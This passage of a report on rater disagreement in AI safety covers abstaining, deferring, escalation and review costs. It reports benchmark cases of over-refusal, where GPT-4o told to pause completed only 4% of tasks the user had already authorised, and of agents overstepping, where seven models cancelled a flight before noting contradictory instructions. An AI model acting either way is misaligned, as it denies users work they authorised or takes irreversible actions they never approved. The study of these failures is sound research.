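AI developers can adopt the stricter practice with little effort. Raters should vote before they see anyone else's vote, including an AI judge's, and discuss the case only afterwards. If they see earlier votes, they may disagree less often even though the answers are no safer.

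### Disputes with no biopsy

The comparison with medicine works best where a later check can show who was right, as when raters disagree about whether a drug dose is dangerous, whether a program contains a security flaw or whether instructions for a weapon would work. A developer can then judge extra review as screening programmes do, by the number of real dangers found for each false alarm. The developer also needs to follow up some of the answers that every rater approved, to find dangers they all missed. Norway's screening programme can learn about cancers that both readers missed only through its records of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

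Even in medicine, researchers cannot always check a diagnosis against the patient's later health. Elmore and colleagues could not do so when pathologists disagreed, because removing the tissue and treating the patient change the course of the disease. They had to rely on a panel of experts, as AI developers often do.

When raters disagree about values, later evidence may not show who was right. The psychiatrists who disagreed about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is not a professional were applying different standards, and no test of the chatbot's answer would prove one of them wrong. A third reader can break the tie, but that only determines which standard applies, so it can't be said to lower the error rate.

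CoDoC can't be copied directly for such cases, because it needs a true result for every case it learns from. A developer could use the majority's vote instead, but the system would then learn to defer to reviewers who tend to side with the majority and treat every dissent as a mistake. Taking the middle of three opinions doesn't transfer well either. Pathologists' diagnoses lie on a scale of severity, but a compromise between answering a dangerous request and refusing it may be an answer that nobody supports.

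Choosing experienced reviewers gave the best results for biopsies, and it makes sense for the factual part of a dispute. A toxicologist can say what a dose would do but has no special authority on whether a competent adult should be able to get that information.

Follow-up can establish how many cancers and false recalls a second reader adds, but not whether finding the extra cancers is worth the extra false recalls. Screening programmes also set different thresholds for recall. Norway recalled 4.1% of women, while standard double reading in the Swedish trial recalled 1.9%.

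## When to abstain, ask, defer or escalate

A system that predicts raters would disagree still has to respond to the request. The best response depends on why they would disagree and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### A response for each cause

When raters disagree about training data, a developer has time to rewrite the rules and collect new votes, but a deployed system has to act while the user waits. Each cause of disagreement therefore needs an immediate response as well as a later fix.

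| Likely cause of the split | What the system does now | What the developer does later |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several plausible readings | Asks one specific question | Looks for requests that keep prompting the same question |
| The answer depends on facts the raters do not know | Defers to someone who knows them | Adds the facts to the guidelines |
| People hold conflicting values | Follows a published policy, or sets out the main positions | Has the policy's owners review it |
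| The raters probably made a mistake | Follows the existing policy | Collects new labels |

A question is worth asking only if different answers would lead to different responses. If a user says their dog behaves badly, it is worth asking what the dog does, because barking and biting call for different training. But a question can't establish good intentions, because a burglar who wants a lock-picking guide can claim to be locked out of their own home.

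Setting out the competing positions works when the user asks about the dispute itself, such as whether assisted dying is wrong. If people disagree about whether the model should give the information at all, as with lock-picking steps, adding a balanced account of the controversy does not address the objection of raters who would withhold it. The developer has to settle such cases by policy and tell users what the policy is.

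Similar distinctions apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, describe three gaps that should stop an agent before its next step:

- *Missing details.* If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent may not know which Sarah or how much, so it should ask for exactly those details.
- *Unconfirmed facts.* If the agent can't tell whether an earlier step worked, it should run one limited check, then hand the task to a person if that doesn't settle the matter.
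- *Missing permission.* If the step would commit the user to something they have not clearly approved, the agent should state what it is about to do and wait for approval.

Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that abstains gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies, and the system sends the case to a suitable person. Frequent abstentions can indicate to the developer that a policy is unclear or a tool is missing. For small ambiguities, the agent can ask a person to choose between preset options, and it uses a default if nobody replies in time. The developer should choose that default carefully, because it will apply whenever staff are too busy to reply.

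### Why abstaining is not neutral

Raters may disagree about whether a model should refuse. In MultiPref, they disagreed about whether a model should help with a video game about overthrowing the US government. A model that refuses because of such a disagreement follows the preference of the raters who wanted a refusal.

Abstaining does less to favor one outcome when the system is a classifier. When Crowd-Calibrator declines to label a post, a moderator can label it instead. But the developer still has to decide whether the post stays up or comes down in the meantime. Similarly, a chatbot that holds back an answer for human review has in effect refused until the review ends, and that delay could be disastrous if the user is asking about an overdose.

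*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety refusal, where answering would be unsafe, from epistemic abstention, where the model cannot answer reliably. A contested request may fit neither description, because the model may know the answer while people disagree about whether giving it is unsafe. In that case, naming the policy that applies would be more honest than saying "I don't know", which would be false, or "that is unsafe", which would present one side's view as fact.

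Abstaining on unanswerable questions and refusing harmful requests are also linked inside models. Lim and colleagues altered the internal activity of three small open models so that they abstained less on unanswerable questions. The models then answered many harmful requests that they had declined before. The experiment required direct access to the models' internals, so it doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect. Still, a developer who makes a model less likely to abstain should repeat the safety tests, and one who strengthens its refusals should check that it still answers harmless questions.

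*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks built in simulated software. In each pair, one task can go ahead, while the other contains a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent scores only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

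The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks that could go ahead but abstained correctly on only 59.1% of the others. Conflicting evidence was the hardest problem, with 28% of pairs correct. In one such task, a document's own data listed its version as 2024, but an official register listed it as 2025.

The agents were no more careful when a mistake would have lasting effects. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something, such as a booking or a file, and on 61.8% of those that only called for a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The benchmark gives equal credit for refusing and asking, so it does not measure whether an agent chose the one that suited the problem. The models date from May 2026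 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Telling a model to be careful can stop it from completing tasks that the user has authorised. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 120 simulated hazardous tasks, which called for a pause, and 24 that the user had fully authorised. With no special instruction, GPT-4o stopped in 53% of the hazardous tasks and completed 79% of the authorised ones. When told to pause if something was missing, it stopped in 83% of the hazardous tasks but completed only 4% of the authorised ones, because it no longer accepted approval that the user had already given. When a separate program checked each action before it ran, GPT-4o stopped in 90% of the hazardous tasks and completed 92% of the authorised ones. Three of the other six models handled the written instruction well.

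### The cost of complying, refusing and reviewing

The standard rule for when to hand over a case comes from Chow (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple version for two labels, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong label and *c* for handing over a case. The system should label a request harmful if the probability of harm is above 1 − *c*, label it harmless if the probability is below *c*, and hand over everything in between. If *c* is 0.2, the system hands over requests whose probability of harm is between 20% and 80%. Review reduces the expected penalty most at 50%, where the system would otherwise be guessing.

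Suppose one mistake is much worse than the other. Complying with a harmful request has a loss of 20, refusing a harmless one has a loss of 1, and a review adds a loss of 0.5. If *p* is the probability that the request is harmful, the expected loss is 20*p* for complying and 1 − *p* for refusing. With a perfect reviewer, the expected loss for review is 0.5. A reviewer who errs 10% of the time lets through some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones, which raises it to 0.5 + 0.1 × 20*p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*), or 0.6 + 1.9*p*.

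| Probability of harm | Comply | Refuse | Perfect review | Review with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0.20** | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.50** | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.90 | **0.50** | 0.79 |
| 30% | 6.00 | 0.70 | **0.50** | 1.17 |
| 50% | 10.00 | **0.50** | **0.50** | 1.55 |
| 80% | 16.00 | **0.20** | 0.50 | 2.12 |

The lowest value in each row is in bold. Perfect review is the best choice when the probability of harm is between 2.5% and 50%. It helps most at about 4.8%, where complying and refusing are equally good. At 50% it adds nothing, because refusing is just as good as review. A developer who reviewed only requests with a probability of harm near 50% would therefore use reviewers' time where it helps least.

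With the less reliable reviewer, the range shrinks to about 3.3% to 13.8%. If the probability of harm starts above 31%, it stays above 4.8% even after this reviewer says "safe". The developer should then refuse regardless of the verdict, so there is no point in asking.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule requires exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice, and costs, which are usually unknown. People may also be disagreeing about the costs themselves, and the rule can show what follows from each view of the harm but can't determine which is right. If complying with a harmful request cost 200, perfect review would be worthwhile from a probability of 0.25%. If it cost 1, review would never be worthwhile, because the better of complying and refusing would have an expected cost of at most 0.5.

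### When a vote share can stand in for the probability of harm

The share of raters who vote "unsafe" can be very different from *p*, even when the question has a right answer. Suppose 10% of requests are harmful, and each of five raters independently flags 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The last column uses the costs above and assumes a perfect reviewer.

| Raters who vote "unsafe" | Vote share | Probability of harm | Cheapest action |
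|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | Below 0.01% | Comply |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.2% | Comply |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 7% | Review |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 74% | Refuse |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 99% | Refuse |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | Above 99.9% | Refuse |

A developer who treated the shares as probabilities would send requests with one flag to a reviewer, although only about one in 460 of those requests is harmful.

The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it overstates the strength of a unanimous vote as evidence if raters make the same mistakes. It is safer to check past cases. If 7% of past requests with two flags out of five turned out to be harmful, 7% is a reasonable estimate for the next one, as long as the raters, rules and mix of requests stay the same.

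In a value conflict, a vote share measures how many people object. If 40% of people find a political joke unacceptable, the joke is not therefore 40% likely to be harmful, because no later check could prove either side wrong. Applying the formula to such votes gives absurd results. With 100 raters and the same error rates, it would give about a 0.01% chance of harm for 40 flags and near certainty for 50.

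The developer could still count objections as a drawback, but deciding how much each one weighs against the benefit to everyone else is a policy question.

### Scarce reviewer time

In learning to defer, a system chooses between answering and handing over a case. CoDoC, for example, passes some mammograms to clinicians. If there are several experts, the system should choose the one with the lowest expected loss plus fee. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends this to choosing what information to give the expert. Extra information is worth buying only if it reduces that expert's expected loss by more than it costs.

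Suppose a general reviewer charges 0.3 to judge a question about drug doses and has an expected loss of 0.9 from mistakes, while a toxicologist charges 0.9 and has an expected loss of 0.2. The toxicologist is the better choice, with a total of 1.1 against the general reviewer's 1.2. If a drug database costs 0.1 to consult and lowers the general reviewer's expected loss to 0.5, the total for the general reviewer with the database is 0.9, and the system should choose that option.

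*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that a long queue raises the cost of review. In the earlier example, if delays raised the cost of a perfect review from 0.5 to 0.8, review would be worthwhile only between 4% and 20%. Above a cost of about 0.95, it would never be worthwhile. The system also gets feedback only on the cases it hands over. If it stops deferring some type of request, no feedback will show whether that was a mistake, so it should keep sending a few randomly chosen requests of that type to people.

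The cases with the most disagreement are not always the most useful to review. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of a second opinion is the loss it is expected to prevent by changing the action, so an opinion that can't change the action has no value, however much the expert knows.

One study estimated the value of a second opinion using an AI that reads chest X-rays and five radiologists. For each radiologist, the majority view of the other four served as the truth. Among the tenth of cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed most, a second opinion had no estimated value in 11% when missed diseases and false alarms were weighted equally. That share was 28% when a missed disease was weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm. It was 97% when the weights were reversed, because the AI's confidence was rarely near the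 83% then needed to report a disease.

When missed diseases and false alarms counted equally and there was time to review 10% of cases, ranking cases by the estimated value of review achieved 88% of the best possible gain. Ranking by how close the AI's estimate was to the decision threshold achieved 74%, and random selection achieved 39%. When a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, ranking by estimated value achieved 100% and ranking by closeness to the threshold achieved 97%. A developer without good data on individual reviewers can therefore do well by reviewing the cases closest to the threshold, which is 4.8% in the earlier example.

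Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) found something similar for the peer review of scientific papers in *When Should Humans Step In?*. An AI model scored each paper on ten aspects, and the system could ask people about only a few of them. With two questions per paper, asking about the aspects with the largest predicted gap between the AI and people predicted the final score 0.08 to 0.14 points worse than the team's own rule did. A large gap can be harmless. If an AI always scores clarity two points too high, the developer can subtract two points without asking anyone.

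The team's rule favours aspects where the AI fails to predict people's judgements and those judgements affect the final score. Three aspects (evidence for the claims, originality and significance) were nearly as informative as all ten. The results are probably optimistic, because the team used an AI model to extract the human judgements from old reviews and based the target on the scores in those same reviews.

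Fewer than 4% of reviews discussed ethics, so the rule never selected it. A rule that learns from past decisions will miss any rare danger for the same reason. Tan and colleagues recommend that the responsible body choose in advance the topics that people must always check, such as safety and privacy. Adding ethics to the list required one more question per paper and changed the prediction error by less than 0.01 points.

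Both studies measured disagreement between an AI and a person, so they do not show how often the same problem affects splits among human raters. The argument about value still applies, because the developer learns from a split only that another opinion may differ from the current plan.

A reviewer also has to be able to fix the problem. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each answer by multiplying the probability of error by how fixable the error is and how much it matters, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, when only 20% could be reviewed. About 60% of the wrong answers went unreviewed whether answers were ranked by this score or by risk alone. But 88% of the wrong answers remained uncorrected with the risk ranking, compared with 72% with the score, which picked out more errors that a reviewer could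 correct from the evidence.

Safety teams should adapt this formula before using it. The value ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed because they were harder to correct. The formula assigns no value to withholding an answer, although that is often enough to deal with a dangerous one. If blocking counted as a fix, an answer would not rank lower just because nobody could rewrite it.

### An escalation ladder for images

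An escalation ladder starts with cheap reviewers and sends only unresolved cases to better ones. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find images near the boundary of a safety policy, though all its raters are AI models.

1. One AI model invents a borderline scene and another generates the image. One example was a vending machine that displayed live puppies in separate compartments.
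2. Three separate calls to the same AI model judge whether the image breaks the policy. The classifier that the team wants to improve also judges it.
3. If the three raters split, they read the arguments for each label and vote once more.
4. If they still disagree, a jury of three stronger AI raters decides by majority, and the system records how each one voted.

Of 392 images, 38 went to debate. The debate produced a unanimous vote on 27, and the other 11 (2.8% of all images) went to the jury, which was unanimous on nine. The stronger model therefore cast 33 votes, compared with the 1,176 it would have cast if the jury had judged every image.

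The ladder saves work by relying on the first raters to disagree when they should. Three calls to one model tend to make the same mistakes, and an image that all three misjudge in the same way does not reach the debate. Agreement after the debate may also mean only that one side's argument was more persuasive. The team did not check the ladder's labels against human verdicts on the same images, so the numbers show how much work it saves but not how often it is right.

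Two trained people labelled 100 images from the disagreement-guided process and 100 from an ordinary one. They disagreed on 24 of the first set and 17 of the second. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 18 percentage points, so the AI raters may not have found more images that people disagree on.

The selected images were useful as examples. On images that an earlier model had misclassified, a classifier given only the written policy missed 41% of the unsafe ones. When it was also given four relevant examples, it missed 30% if the examples came from 350 ordinary images and 25% if they came from 50 images that had caused disagreement.

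To decide real requests with the ladder, a developer should use different models at the first step, put people on the jury, and have people check a random sample of the images that pass unanimously.

### Dissent to force a review

If one "unsafe" vote triggers a review, a rater who dislikes a topic can delay every answer about it. When reviewers are overworked and the default is to refuse, the delay becomes a veto, like the one a strong penalty on contested answers gives to small groups.

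Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who misreport their preferences to influence a model. They prove that in the worst case, one such rater can make an existing training method produce an almost arbitrarily bad result. Methods that fully remove the incentive to lie can also do badly. In the worst case, they achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, where *k* is the number of raters.

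Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and uses the median, which limits the effect of exaggeration. If five people rate the harm of an answer as 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, both the mean and the median are 40. If the last person claims 100 instead, the mean rises to 48 but the median stays at 40.

The median rating is suitable for making the final decision but not for raising a warning, because it ignores a lone rater whether that rater noticed a veiled threat or exaggerated. The developer can instead let any rater request a review, require a written reason, and have other people make the decision. A false alarm then wastes some time but does not determine the outcome.

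Who dissents also matters. In US federal appeals courts, panels of three judges decide most cases, and the full court can vote to rehear one. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2016) found that a dissent more often led to a rehearing and a reversal when it went against the dissenting judge's own preferences. According to LSE's *Judicial dissents from ideological allies in lower court cases are more likely*, a dissent from an ideological ally can raise the probability of a rehearing from 3% to 17%.

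The same reasoning applies to raters. Suppose a request has a 1% chance of being harmful. If a lenient rater, who flags 60% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, flags it, the chance of harm rises to 11%, which is enough to justify a review at the costs used earlier. If a strict rater, who flags 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, flags the same request, the chance rises to only 2.3%, just below the level at which review is worthwhile. Raters who object indiscriminately therefore have less influence, and no one has to prove that they acted in bad faith.

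The developer should estimate these rates from cases with a known outcome. If the developer instead measures agreement with the majority, a rater who recognises a harm that most others miss will appear to raise false alarms. Raters may also stop dissenting if they lose pay for disagreeing, which would remove the signal.

### Who should make the final decision

For a factual dispute, the final reviewers should be people who have judged similar cases correctly before. Experts can apply different standards, so several should review each dispute, and they should vote independently.

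Expertise matters less in a value conflict, and the panel should include people who would bear the harm, since they may notice what others miss, as in DisaBench. It should also include people who would lose access to the information and someone accountable for the policy.

The developer should decide the panel's composition before seeing how the raters voted. A different jury can reverse a verdict, as in Jury Learning, so anyone who can choose the panel case by case can often choose the result. Drawing raters at random from a suitable pool, as US appeals courts do with their judges, makes this harder.

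Tan and colleagues argue that in important matters a qualified person should make the final decision and be able to override the system or order a full review. That person should see the AI's scores, the human judgements and a list of the issues that no human examined.

The final panel may also split. If its members disagree about facts, the developer can choose the action with the lower expected harm until better evidence is available. If they disagree about values, adding reviewers will only measure the split more precisely, so the policy's owners need to have published a default in advance, with a date for reconsidering it.
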